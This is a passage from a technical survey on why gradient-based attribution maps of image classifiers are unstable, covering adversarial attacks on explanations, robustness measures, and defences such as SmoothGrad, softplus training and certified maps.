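The two inputs are about 0.0028 apart. Suppose this function is the score of one class, and the only other class always scores 0. The gap between the scores is 0.501 and shrinks by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the prediction has a certified radius of 0.501, about 177 times the distance between the two inputs. The certificate is correct, and the score is the same at both inputs, but the first map attributes the score entirely to $x_1$ and the second attributes it entirely to $x_2$.

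Integrated gradients do not smooth out the sudden change here, because the kink lies on the diagonal $x_1=x_2$, and the straight lines from the baseline to the two inputs stay on opposite sides of it.

The example also rules out the argument that an explanation must be stable if the output is, since the two outputs are exactly equal.

The networks with the best robustness certificates may be particularly prone to abrupt changes in gradient direction. Their designers try to keep the gradient's length at 1 everywhere, because a shorter gradient makes the certified radius smaller than it could be. A function whose gradient has constant length can be nonlinear only if the gradient changes direction, and in networks that use MaxMin or absolute values, this happens at kinks. How often it happens close to real images has to be measured.

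### Smooth functions can do the same

The kink isn't essential. Take

$$f(x)=\frac{L}{\omega}\sin(\omega x).$$

The function $f(x) = (L/\omega)\sin(\omega x)$ is infinitely differentiable. Its slope, $L\cos(\omega x)$, never exceeds $L$ in size, but its second derivative, $-L\omega\sin(\omega x)$, reaches $L\omega$ in size. With $L=1$ and $\omega=1000$, the function stays between $-0.001$ and $0.001$, yet its slope falls from 1 at $x=0$ to 0 at about $x=0.0016$ and $-1$ at about $x=0.0031$. If $f(x)$ were added to a model's output, with $x$ as one of the model's inputs, the output would change by at most 0.001, which hardly any test of the predictions would detect, but the derivative with respect to that input could change by up to 1.

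Integrated gradients cope well with this ripple. From a baseline of zero, the score is just the ripple's height at $x$, so it is never more than 0.001. A smoothed version of the maximum still defeats them, though. Since $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, we can round off the kink by replacing the ReLU with the softplus function,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big),$$

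which comes closer to the ReLU as $\beta$ increases. The result has the Lipschitz constant 1 for every $\beta$. With $\beta=10{,}000$, the integrated gradients at the two inputs in the table are about $(0.484,\,0.017)$ and $(0.017,\,0.484)$. The credit still changes hands almost completely.

What the map needs is a limit on the input curvature, the largest eigenvalue (in size) of the matrix of second derivatives. If the curvature is at most $K$ everywhere on the straight line between two inputs, then

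$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x')\|_2\le K\,\|x-x'\|_2 ,$$

and this limit does shrink with the distance. The Lipschitz constant reveals little about $K$:

| Function | Lipschitz constant | Largest input curvature |
|---|---|---|
| $1000x$ | 1000 | 0 |
| $\sin(1000x)/1000$ | 1 | 1000 |
| Smoothed maximum, $\beta=10{,}000$ | 1 | 5000 |
| $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | 1 | no limit, because of the kink |

The function with by far the largest Lipschitz constant is the only one whose saliency map never changes.

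### A theorem that seems to prove the opposite

In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) state a theorem that appears to contradict all this. Like Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, they measure a saliency map's robustness by its own local Lipschitz constant, $\lambda$. According to their Theorem 1, if the model is $L$-Lipschitz in the same neighbourhood, then $\lambda$ is at most $O(L)$, which normally means at most some fixed multiple of $L$. If this were true, a small Lipschitz constant would guarantee a stable map.

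The proof runs as follows:

1. Pick the point $x^*$ in the neighbourhood of $x$ for which the change in the map, divided by the distance from $x$, is largest. This largest ratio is $\lambda$.
2. By the triangle inequality, the two gradients differ by at most $2L$.
3. Therefore $\lambda\le 2L/\|x-x^*\|_2$.

They conclude from the last line that $\lambda$ is proportional to $L$. But the distance in the denominator depends on the function and on $x$, and it can be arbitrarily small. For the two inputs in the maximum example, the formula gives about 707, while the true ratio is 500, and both grow without limit as the inputs approach the diagonal from opposite sides. For the sine function, $\lambda$ can be as large as $L\omega$, and $\omega$ can be any number while $L$ stays at 1. At the points where the sine bends most, the ratio is largest in the limit as $x^*$ approaches $x$, so the formula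 would divide by zero.

The proof also has a smaller gap: it uses a lemma that assumes a continuously differentiable model, but the paper is mostly about ReLU networks, which aren't differentiable everywhere. This gap is easy to repair, since the gradient's length is at most $L$ wherever the gradient exists. No repair can fix the division by a variable distance, because the examples contradict the conclusion.

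The theorem's $2L$ limit is correct, so if $L$ is 0.01, no two gradients can differ by more than 0.02. A uniform bound on the ratio also holds for inputs that can't get arbitrarily close to each other. Two different images stored in an ordinary file are at least 1/255 apart, so for them the ratio is at most $510L$. However, this only restates the $2L$ limit, and it still allows the whole map to change in a single brightness step. Multiplying a model's scores by a constant multiplies both $L$ and $\lambda$ by that constant. In that sense they are proportional for a single model, but this doesn't help anyone compare two models.

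Wang and colleagues do give the right condition in their Theorem 3, which bounds the change in a map, to a first approximation, by the distance times the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix. Their training method follows from Theorem 3, so the error in Theorem 1 doesn't affect it.

### What happens when software normalises the map

$L$ controls only the gradient's length, and software usually removes this information when it rescales a saliency map for display, for example so that the attributions add up to 1. Dividing a model's output scores by a million shrinks $L$ without making the predictions more robust, and it leaves the rescaled map unchanged.

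A gentler slope can even make the normalised map less stable. For example, the function $f(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12x_1^2+s\,x_2$ has gradient $(x_1,s)$ and curvature 1 for every $s$. When $x_1$ moves from 0 to 0.1, its share of the credit rises from 0 to 9% if $s=1$, but from 0 to 50% if $s=0.1$, although the function is much flatter in the second case. In general, the gradient's direction can turn at a rate of up to the curvature divided by the gradient's length. Making a network flatter without making it less curved therefore weakens the stability guarantee for the normalised map, which is the one people see.

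### Attacks on attributions

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched real image classifiers for small changes to a photograph that alter its attribution map as much as possible without altering the predicted class. At most, they let each pixel value change by 8 on its scale of 0 to 255.

The search takes 300 small steps, each in a direction that makes the new map less like the original. It then returns the image whose map differs most from the original, among those that still get the original prediction. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant between kinks, so its derivative is zero and gives the search no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU with softplus during the search, and found that the resulting images also worked against the original network.

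They tried three goals:

- The top-$k$ attack lowers the combined score of the $k$ pixels that were most important at the start.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- The targeted attack concentrates the scores in a region that the attacker has chosen.

The main test used 512 ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network. It covered saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. No predicted class changed and the network's confidence barely changed, but the top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks altered the maps far more than random changes of the same size. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. In one targeted example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but all three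 maps shifted to highlight a cloud above it. The targeted attack has no average result because someone has to choose a region for each image.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the attacker choose the entire map. Given a target map $h^t$, they looked for an altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$ that minimises

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}})-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}})-g(x)\|^2 ,$$

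where $h$ is the attribution method, $g$ the network's output, and $\gamma$ the weight on keeping the output unchanged. The second term covers the whole list of class probabilities, so the attack has to preserve the network's confidence as well as its answer.

They attacked six attribution methods on VGG-16, an older 16-layer image classifier, using 100 randomly selected images for each method. They altered each image so that its attribution map would resemble that of another random image. In one example, a photograph of a dog was given a cat's map. In another, the map spelled out the message that it had been manipulated. All the images kept their predicted class, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack gave comparable results on three other network designs and also worked on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

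Both attacks require access to the network's gradients, but an attacker who wants to alter integrated gradients can avoid the many gradient computations the method needs. Wang and colleagues found that changes designed only to alter the saliency maps of 200 ImageNet photographs also altered their integrated gradients. They attribute this to a ridge in the model's output. If the original and altered images lie on opposite sides of the ridge, the straight lines from the baseline to the two images may also pass through regions where the gradients are quite different, as in the maximum example.

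Integrated gradients are still somewhat steadier than saliency multiplied by the input. When Wang and colleagues attacked each method directly on a 50-layer network, the angle-based distance between the original and altered maps was about 18% smaller for integrated gradients.

### Curvature as the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues explain these results geometrically. All the inputs with the same score for a particular class form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. An attacker can move an input along this surface without changing the score. The gradient keeps its direction if the surface is flat, but if the surface bends sharply, a short move is enough to change the gradient's direction.

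For the function $\max(x_1,x_2)$, the surface where the score is 0.501 has a right-angled corner at $(0.501,0.501)$. The two inputs from the table lie on this surface, on either side of the corner, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees between them.

They turned this into a theorem about softplus networks. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient divided by its length, and suppose that its length never falls below some positive number. Then for two nearby points on the same surface

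$$\|n(x)-n(x')\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(x,x')\le\beta C\,d(x,x') .$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest bend in the surface, $d$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights and on that minimum length. The distance along the surface can be much greater than the straight-line distance. The difference is small in the maximum example (0.004 against 0.0028), but on a strongly folded surface two almost identical images could be far apart along the surface, and then the theorem guarantees very little.

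The proof bounds the network's slope and curvature separately. The bound on the gradient's length is a product of the norms of the weight matrices and doesn't depend on $\beta$. The bound on the second derivatives is $\beta$ times another expression in the weights, so it goes to infinity as $\beta$ increases and the softplus network approaches a ReLU network. For a fixed $\beta$, small weights limit the curvature too. Weight constraints of the kind that keep the Lipschitz constant small can therefore help stabilise the gradient, but only if the activation function is smooth.

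A large upper bound on curvature doesn't prove that the curvature is large or that it causes the fragility. Dombrowski and colleagues found better evidence by computing the maps with a low $\beta$ while leaving the classifier unchanged. Much of the manipulation disappeared, and direct attacks on the smoothed maps were less successful.

Ghorbani and colleagues also trace the fragility to second derivatives, and add that images are vulnerable because they consist of so many numbers. Their simplest case is a single neuron, $S=q(w^\top x)$, where $q$ is nonlinear. If every input changes by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction, the relative change in each derivative is proportional to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. With equal weights and $\|w\|_2=1$, the norm $\|w\|_1$ is $\sqrt d$, or 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. This example supports their explanation only weakly, because all the derivatives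 change by the same factor and the normalised map, which their experiments measure, stays the same. The map's pattern can change only if there are at least two neurons.

The single neuron is also a special case because the input change that most affects the map is the one that most affects the prediction. In larger networks, these changes can point in different directions. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and report that they can be at right angles. A Lipschitz certificate covers every direction but applies only to the prediction, so it doesn't protect the map against a change that barely affects the prediction.

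### Which part is fragile?

A saliency map is meant to show how sensitive the network is at one particular input. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that if the map changes completely after a tiny change to the image, both maps may be correct, because the network's sensitivities changed too. In the maximum example, the output depends only on $x_1$ at the first input and only on $x_2$ at the second. Both maps are faithful in the narrow sense that they show the local slope, and a steadier map would have to show something else.

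*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that robustness scores should therefore distinguish a poor attribution method from an accurate explanation of a poorly trained network. The usual attack results don't, so they can't show on their own that a method is wrong. They do show that a conclusion drawn from the attribution map, such as "the diagnosis depends on this part of the scan", may not hold for an image that looks exactly the same.

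### Attacks without gradients

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, describe an attack that needs only the model's predictions and its explanations. It takes a single step instead of a long search:

1. Find the class that the model considers second most likely for the original image.
2. Take an image from that class that the model recognises with very high confidence, and ask for its attribution map.
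3. Select the colour values with the highest positive scores in that map.
4. Blend those values faintly into the same positions in the original image.

They compared the results with those of Gaussian noise. The figures below are for the faintest blend they tried, which mixes 3% of the second image into the top 10% of the positively scored values. The change is the total absolute difference between the maps before and after, as a percentage of the original map. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference inputs to approximate Shapley values. ViT-B16 is an image transformer.

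| Network | Attribution method | Change after attack | Change after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Saliency | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B16 | Saliency | 49.8% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 71.9% | 31.5% |

In all four cases, the attack changed the model's confidence by only about one percentage point on average. For the ResNet, most of the change in the attribution maps isn't specific to the attack, since noise changes them nearly as much. When only the top 1% or 5% of values are considered, noise changed the ResNet's DeepLIFT SHAP maps slightly more than the attack did. For the transformer, the attack had about twice the effect of noise. The transformer's predictions were usually steadier than the ResNet's, so this is another case where stable predictions didn't come with stable explanations.

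The percentages can be large even when the picture on the screen looks the same, because the maps aren't normalised. For example, doubling every score in a map would count as a 100% change.

Explanations that don't use gradients are vulnerable too. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its usual heatmap shows how similar its internal description of each image patch is to that of a phrase such as "bench". This heatmap doesn't require gradients, although the attack uses them to find the change to the input. On ImageNet, 62% to 71% of the most highlighted patches stayed the same after the attack (an intersection-over-union of 0.45 to 0.55), while no class probability changed by more than about 0.004. On Flickr30k, another collection of photographs, 84% to 93% stayed the same.

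A Lipschitz constant would be more useful for these heatmaps than for saliency maps, because the heatmaps come directly from the network's outputs. Saliency maps consist of derivatives, which is the only reason the $2L$ problem arises. If each patch's description were $L$-Lipschitz, its similarity to a fixed phrase vector of length 1 would be too, so small changes to the image could cause only small changes in the heatmap.

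### How much of the fragility comes from the measure?

Even without an attack, random changes to an image can displace most of a map's highest-scoring pixels. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each value by 8 levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three attribution methods. Those 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of the image, so a map can lose most of them without looking very different. In an appendix, they note that random changes did not substantially alter the maps' overall shape. Of their three measures, the distance the map's centre moved agreed best with what people would notice.

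In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object mainly that the standard overlap measure treats a high score that moves by one pixel as completely lost. They propose that a top pixel should still count if it lies within $w$ pixels of a top pixel in the other map. For integrated gradients on two datasets of small greyscale images (handwritten digits and clothing), the top-$k$ attack left an overlap of about 40% by the standard measure. Allowing for one-pixel shifts raised the measured overlap to over 90%.

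They also applied random changes to ImageNet photographs, using an ordinary ResNet50:

| Attribution method | Exact overlap | Overlap within 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 38% | 79% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 76% |
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 71% |

The objection to exact overlap is convincing, but the replacement measure is lenient. A tolerance of three pixels gives each top pixel a window of 49 pixels. If 1,000 pixels were scattered at random over an image of 224 by 224, their windows would cover roughly 60% of it, so two unrelated maps could score about 60%, compared with 2% under the exact measure. Real maps are more clustered, which changes the figure, but an overlap of 71% is clearly weaker evidence of stability than it sounds.

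Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps from before and after a change to the image. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with the new measure and 30% with the old one. However, they counted an answer as agreeing with the new measure even if the person found the two maps dissimilar, as long as both seemed related to the image. The survey is therefore better evidence that the maps still look plausible after the change than that they look the same.

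Other researchers measure the average change in attributions instead of the worst case. For small input changes, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes the index $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between an input's attribution and those of its randomly altered copies. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of sensor noise, but an average can hide a rare direction in which the attribution changes completely. The paper's theoretical limit for this case also relies on the attribution map being locally Lipschitz, an assumption that fails at a kink.

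The choice of measure can't explain the results of Dombrowski and colleagues. They compared each manipulated map with its target, the map of a different photograph, using correlation, squared error and a measure of visual similarity, and found the two closely alike. A shift of one or two pixels wouldn't make one photograph's map resemble another's.

It is less clear how much an attacker could lower scores on the more tolerant overlap measure. Kamath and colleagues rewrote the top-$k$ attack to target this measure directly, and were surprised to find the new attack weaker than the original, even by the new measure. They suspect that a strong attack would need fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds such an attack, or proves a limit on how much the maps can change, the high scores show only that the existing attacks fail.

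## What has to be added to make gradient-based attributions stable?

There are three main ways to limit how much a gradient-based attribution map changes between nearby inputs: average the gradient over noisy copies of the input, train a network with lower curvature, or keep the network and certify the parts of its map that remain stable. A small Lipschitz constant helps a good deal with averaging and somewhat with training.

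### Averaging the gradient

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and takes the average:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+z)\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the average gradient over noisy copies of $x$ is the exact gradient of another model, $f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+z)]$, which averages the original model's output over Gaussian noise $z$ added to the input. Moving $x$ moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the slope of the average output is the average of the slopes. This holds even if $f$ has kinks, because a noisy copy almost surely doesn't land on one.

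If the original model is $L$-Lipschitz, the averaged gradient is Lipschitz too:

1. Let $p_x(y)$ be the density of the noisy copies of $x$. Then $\mathrm{SG}(x)=\int\nabla f(y)\,p_x(y)\,dy$. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes only the weights in this integral. The gradients in it stay the same.
2. No gradient is longer than $L$, so the two averages differ by at most $L\int|p_x(y)-p_{x'}(y)|\,dy$.
3. For two Gaussians whose centres are $d$ apart, that integral equals $2\,[2\Psi(d/2\sigma)-1]$, where $\Psi$ is again the share of the standard bell curve to the left of a value.
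4. The slope of $\Psi$ is never more than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the integral is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\;d/\sigma$.

Therefore

$$\|\mathrm{SG}(x)-\mathrm{SG}(x')\|_2\le\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{L}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|_2\approx0.80\,\frac{L}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

The SmoothGrad bound shrinks as the two inputs get closer, unlike the $2L$ limit for plain saliency. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at the earlier points $(0.501,0.499)$ and $(0.499,0.501)$, SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.1$ gives about $(0.506,0.494)$ and $(0.494,0.506)$, while the plain gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The change in the SmoothGrad map divided by the distance between the inputs is about 5.6, below the bound of 8.0. For $|x|$, this ratio equals the bound at zero, so no smaller constant works for every Lipschitz function.

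Wang and colleagues assume that the model's output never exceeds $F$ in size and get the constant $2F/\sigma^2$. Their bound needs no Lipschitz constant for the model, so it also covers models that have none, such as most transformers. But it is usually weaker than the bound above when the noise is small. For a class probability with $F=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, their constant is 200, compared with $8L$. Subtracting ½ from the probability halves $F$ without changing the gradient, which lowers their constant to 100. Their bound doesn't apply to the maximum, because its output is unbounded.

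*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives the second bound. It states the constant as $L/(2\sigma)$, with $L$ written as the greatest Euclidean length of the gradient. This constant is too small, because for the maximum it gives 5.0 and the actual ratio is 5.6. The proof uses the whole integral from step 2 as the total variation distance between the two distributions, then applies Pinsker's inequality, which bounds half of that integral. Correcting this factor of two gives $L/\sigma$, which is slightly looser than $0.80\,L/\sigma$.

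### How far the guarantee reaches

Two gradients can never differ by more than $2L$, so the new bound is informative only when the inputs are less than about $2.5\sigma$ apart. Wang and colleagues used noise of about $\sigma=0.2$ on ImageNet, on a scale from 0 to 1, which puts that limit at about 0.5. Within the usual certified radius of 0.14, the map can change by at most $0.56L$. But an attack that changes every value by 8 levels moves the image by 12, where the new bound adds nothing to the $2L$ limit.

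The bound also limits the change in the map as a whole, rather than in each pixel. If the gradient of a 1-Lipschitz network has length 1 and spreads evenly over the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet photograph, each entry is about 0.0026, so a permitted change of 0.56 could rearrange a great many of them. When the noisy gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel. Their average may then be much shorter than $L$, and the same absolute change becomes larger once software normalises the map.

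Software can use only a finite number of noisy copies, which adds sampling error. With $n$ copies, the root-mean-square error of the map is at most $L/\sqrt n$, or $0.14L$ for the 50 copies that Wang and colleagues used. Two runs on the same photograph can therefore differ noticeably. Agarwal and colleagues found that on small networks for bankruptcy and online shopping data, the maps became stable after a few hundred copies. However, they measured stability with ten random neighbours per input and did not test adversarial perturbations.

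On large images, averaging makes attribution maps more stable under attack. Each score in the table combines the cosine distances between the maps before and after attacks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels, and lower scores mean steadier maps. The table covers the top-$k$ attack and the attack that imitates another image's map. In this comparison, Wang and colleagues multiplied every gradient by the input except integrated gradients, which already include that factor. Uniform Gradient is their variant of SmoothGrad with uniform noise.

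| Images and attack | Saliency | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top-$k$ | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, imitation | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet, top-$k$ | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet, imitation | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

SmoothGrad roughly halves the score on ImageNet and does about as well as integrated gradients on CIFAR-10. Most of these attacks are far larger than $2.5\sigma$, so the ImageNet improvement is an empirical finding, and a stronger attack might undo some of it.

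### The price of averaging

SmoothGrad explains a heavily blurred version of the model. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each color value of an ImageNet photograph moves it a Euclidean distance of about 78, more than six times as far as the 8-level attack does.

The function $f(x)=\sin(30x)/30$ has slope 1 at $x=0$, but SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.1$ returns 0.011 because the noise averages the slope over several waves. That value describes the broad trend better than the exact slope does, but it understates the effect of a small change to this input by a factor of 90.

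Using the blurred model for the prediction as well avoids the mismatch, because SmoothGrad is then the saliency map of the model in use. Blurring can't increase a Lipschitz constant, so the same $L$ still certifies the predictions. But every prediction then has the drawbacks of randomised smoothing.

### A smoother activation function

Replacing the ReLU with softplus rounds off the kinks. For a single neuron, this is nearly the same as SmoothGrad, because a ReLU blurred with Gaussian noise closely resembles softplus. In the maximum example, softplus with $\beta\approx11$ has the same greatest curvature, 5.6, as Gaussian blurring with $\sigma=0.1$.

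In a deep network with smooth layers, the Lipschitz constants help to determine the curvature. Let the curvature $K$ of a layer be the Lipschitz constant of its Jacobian. If a layer $g$ follows the layers $f$, the chain rule gives

$$K_{g\circ f}\le K_g\,L_f^2+L_g\,K_f .$$

A network of ten layers, each with curvature 1 and Lipschitz constant 1, has a total curvature of at most 10. If each layer's Lipschitz constant is 2 instead, the bound is 523,776. Srinivas and colleagues used this kind of layer-by-layer decomposition in 2022 to train low-curvature networks. They combined a softplus variant with normalisation layers whose Lipschitz constant is limited, and reported steadier gradients at similar accuracy.

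Designers of the networks with the best certificates want a slope of 1 everywhere, which a nonlinear score can have only if it has kinks somewhere. If a score has slope 1 everywhere and no kinks, following its gradient uphill raises it by exactly the distance travelled. A 1-Lipschitz function can rise that fast only along a straight line, so the path is straight, and it continues forever in both directions. Comparing any other point with distant points on this line leaves only one possible value for the score there, and that value makes the function linear. The kinks of a nonlinear score needn't be close to the data, however. For example, the distance to a fixed point has slope 1 and a kink only at that point.

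Smoothing reduces this slope. At $x_1=x_2$, the gradient of the smoothed maximum is $(½,½)$, which has length 0.71, so certified radii near there are smaller than they could be.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) tested softplus and several other remedies on a ResNet50 trained from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They scaled each saliency map to length 1 and searched for the small input change that altered it most. Their sensitivity score is approximately the distance between the original and altered maps, so 0 means no change and 2 means a complete reversal.

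| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.005 | 77% | 0.61 | normal |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | about normal |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | normal |
| Penalty on the size of the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | about four times normal |
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.5 | 83% | 0.10 | normal |

A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to turning the attribution map by about 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. Training with softplus from the start gives most of the benefit but lowers accuracy by two points. Switching to softplus after training, with $\beta=1$, makes the map perfectly stable but leaves the classifier no better than chance. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the accuracy by using softplus only to compute the map. But with $\beta$ this low, the map explains the softplus network, which classifies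 no better than chance.

### Penalising curvature

Wang and colleagues' Smooth Surface Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss $\ell$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x,y)+c\,\xi_{\max}(x)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. For a ReLU network they use a formula from Singla and colleagues (2019),

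$$H=W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores and $p$ is the list of class probabilities. With ten classes, the eigenvalues that matter come from a ten-by-ten matrix, so the penalty is cheap.

On CIFAR-10 it lowered the saliency score from 0.70 to 0.45 under the top-$k$ attack and from 0.72 to 0.41 under the imitation attack. An older method, IG-NORM, penalises changes in the integrated gradients directly. Its attributions were far more stable, with scores of 0.12 and 0.03, but its training accuracy was only 49.5%, against 81.2%, and each pass through the data took more than twice as long. Wang and colleagues say that IG-NORM was sensitive to the network's starting weights and that they report its best run.

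However, the formula for $H$ leaves out the kinks. Between kinks the scores are linear, so the only curvature comes from the softmax that turns scores into probabilities. For a classifier with the scores $\max(x_1,x_2)$ and 0, the largest eigenvalue is 0.235 at both $(0.501,0.499)$ and $(0.499,0.501)$. The saliency map flips between these two points, but the penalty can't detect the change.

The largest eigenvalue of $H$ is closely related to the Lipschitz constant. If the list of scores is $L$-Lipschitz, the eigenvalue is at most $L^2/2$, and it goes to zero when the network is very confident. Penalizing it is therefore largely a way of penalizing steep scores. The attribution maps became steadier in the experiments, but the formula doesn't explain why they should change less at the kinks.

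Another approach, which Wang and colleagues mention, is MMR, a method that pushes the borders between a ReLU network's linear pieces away from the training examples. If there is no border within a distance $r$ of an input, the saliency map of a class score is constant within that distance. This is the strongest guarantee for a gradient-based map, but Wang and colleagues point out that provable defences of this kind didn't scale to large networks.

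### Larger learning rates

The method in the last row of the table above, which Mehrpanah and colleagues call implicit curvature regularisation, only requires training with larger steps. It needs no penalty or new activation function.

The learning rate limits how sharply the loss can curve, as a function of the weights, at a solution where training settles. Suppose the loss near a solution is $\tfrac12aw^2$ for a single weight $w$, so its curvature is $a$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta a$, so training settles there only if $a<2/\eta$. This limit is 400 when $\eta=0.005$ but only 4 when $\eta=0.5$, and training leaves solutions with curvature above the limit.

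The second part goes from weights to inputs. The first layer multiplies the input by weights, so a small change to the input has the same effect as some small change to the weights. A network that reacts little to changes in its weights should therefore react little to changes in its input. More precisely,

$$c\;\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_x f\|^2\le\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2,$$

where $c$ depends on the network and the data. This is a limit on the average squared slope, and Mehrpanah and colleagues turn it into a limit on curvature with the same softmax formula as before, so the kinks drop out again.

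The paper concludes that, on average, a larger learning rate gives lower input curvature. The two parts of its proof only show that the upper bound on the curvature, proportional to $1/(c\eta)$, falls as the learning rate $\eta$ grows, provided $c$ doesn't shrink. A network trained with small steps might be far below its bound, and then the curvature could rise even as the bound falls. The proof assumes this doesn't happen.

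The experiments are better evidence, with some reservations:

- The ordinary network had a deliberately low learning rate, so that every rival method could also train with it. Anyone who tunes the learning rate for accuracy may already have much of the benefit.
- The search took only ten steps. Mehrpanah and colleagues explained log-probabilities, whose second derivatives aren't zero in a ReLU network, but these derivatives come from the softmax alone and don't lead the search towards a kink. The sensitivities of the ReLU networks may therefore be too low. In a softplus network the search can follow all of the curvature, so the 0.10 in that row is the more convincing one.
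- The effect varies. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18's saliency sensitivity fell from 0.35 to 0.24, but that of its integrated gradients rose from 0.11 to 0.14. Training with softplus brought them down to 0.08 and 0.04.

They haven't tried it on the full ImageNet or on pretrained networks. For a vision transformer on Imagenette, the larger rate had to be cut to a tenth in the final classification layer to keep training stable. Accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, and sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

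### Attention maps are different

People often explain a transformer by its attention weights instead of its gradients. An attention map shows how much weight the network gives to each patch of the image, in one layer or traced through all of them. Larger learning rates mostly failed to make these maps stable. The table gives sensitivities for vision transformers on Imagenette, first with the standard softmax and then with a replacement that doesn't force the weights to add up to 1.

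| Attention map | Softmax, ordinary | Softmax, larger rate | No softmax, ordinary | No softmax, larger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout (traced through the layers) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow (another way of tracing) | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

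Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the failure using entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax attention weights are spread. If these weights have to stay almost equal, an attacker can't change them much. Larger learning rates increase the magnitude of the weight matrices that produce the attention scores, so the attention becomes more concentrated and can shift further.

The ordinary network's stability is of little use, though, because its map is stable only as a result of being nearly uniform. Its average entropy was 5.26 out of a possible 5.27, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 192 of the 196 patches. With the larger learning rate, the equivalent is about 153 patches, so the map is somewhat more informative and also easier to change.

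Removing the softmax lets the larger rate help with three of the five maps, but the last-layer map remains more sensitive than it was with softmax (0.33 against 0.14). The replacement also worked only with the GELU activation function, and it can't reuse the weights of existing pretrained transformers.

### Certifying the map itself

Certification proves which parts of an attribution map survive small input changes, without altering the network. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) credits Levine and colleagues (2019) with doing this first. They modified SmoothGrad to sparsify each noisy gradient before averaging, and proved a lower limit on how many of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels stay in the top $k$.

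The proof is much like the one for randomised smoothing of predictions. If each noisy map gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1, the same radius formula applies, with the average scores of two pixels in place of the vote shares of two classes. With $\sigma=0.15$ and averages of 0.9 and 0.1, the first pixel's average stays above the second's within a radius of 0.19. The guaranteed overlap is the number of pixels that cannot be overtaken.

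A guaranteed overlap is one number for the whole image, and it doesn't tell a doctor which part of the highlighted area to rely on. Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, with $\sigma=0.15$, and compute an attribution map for each.
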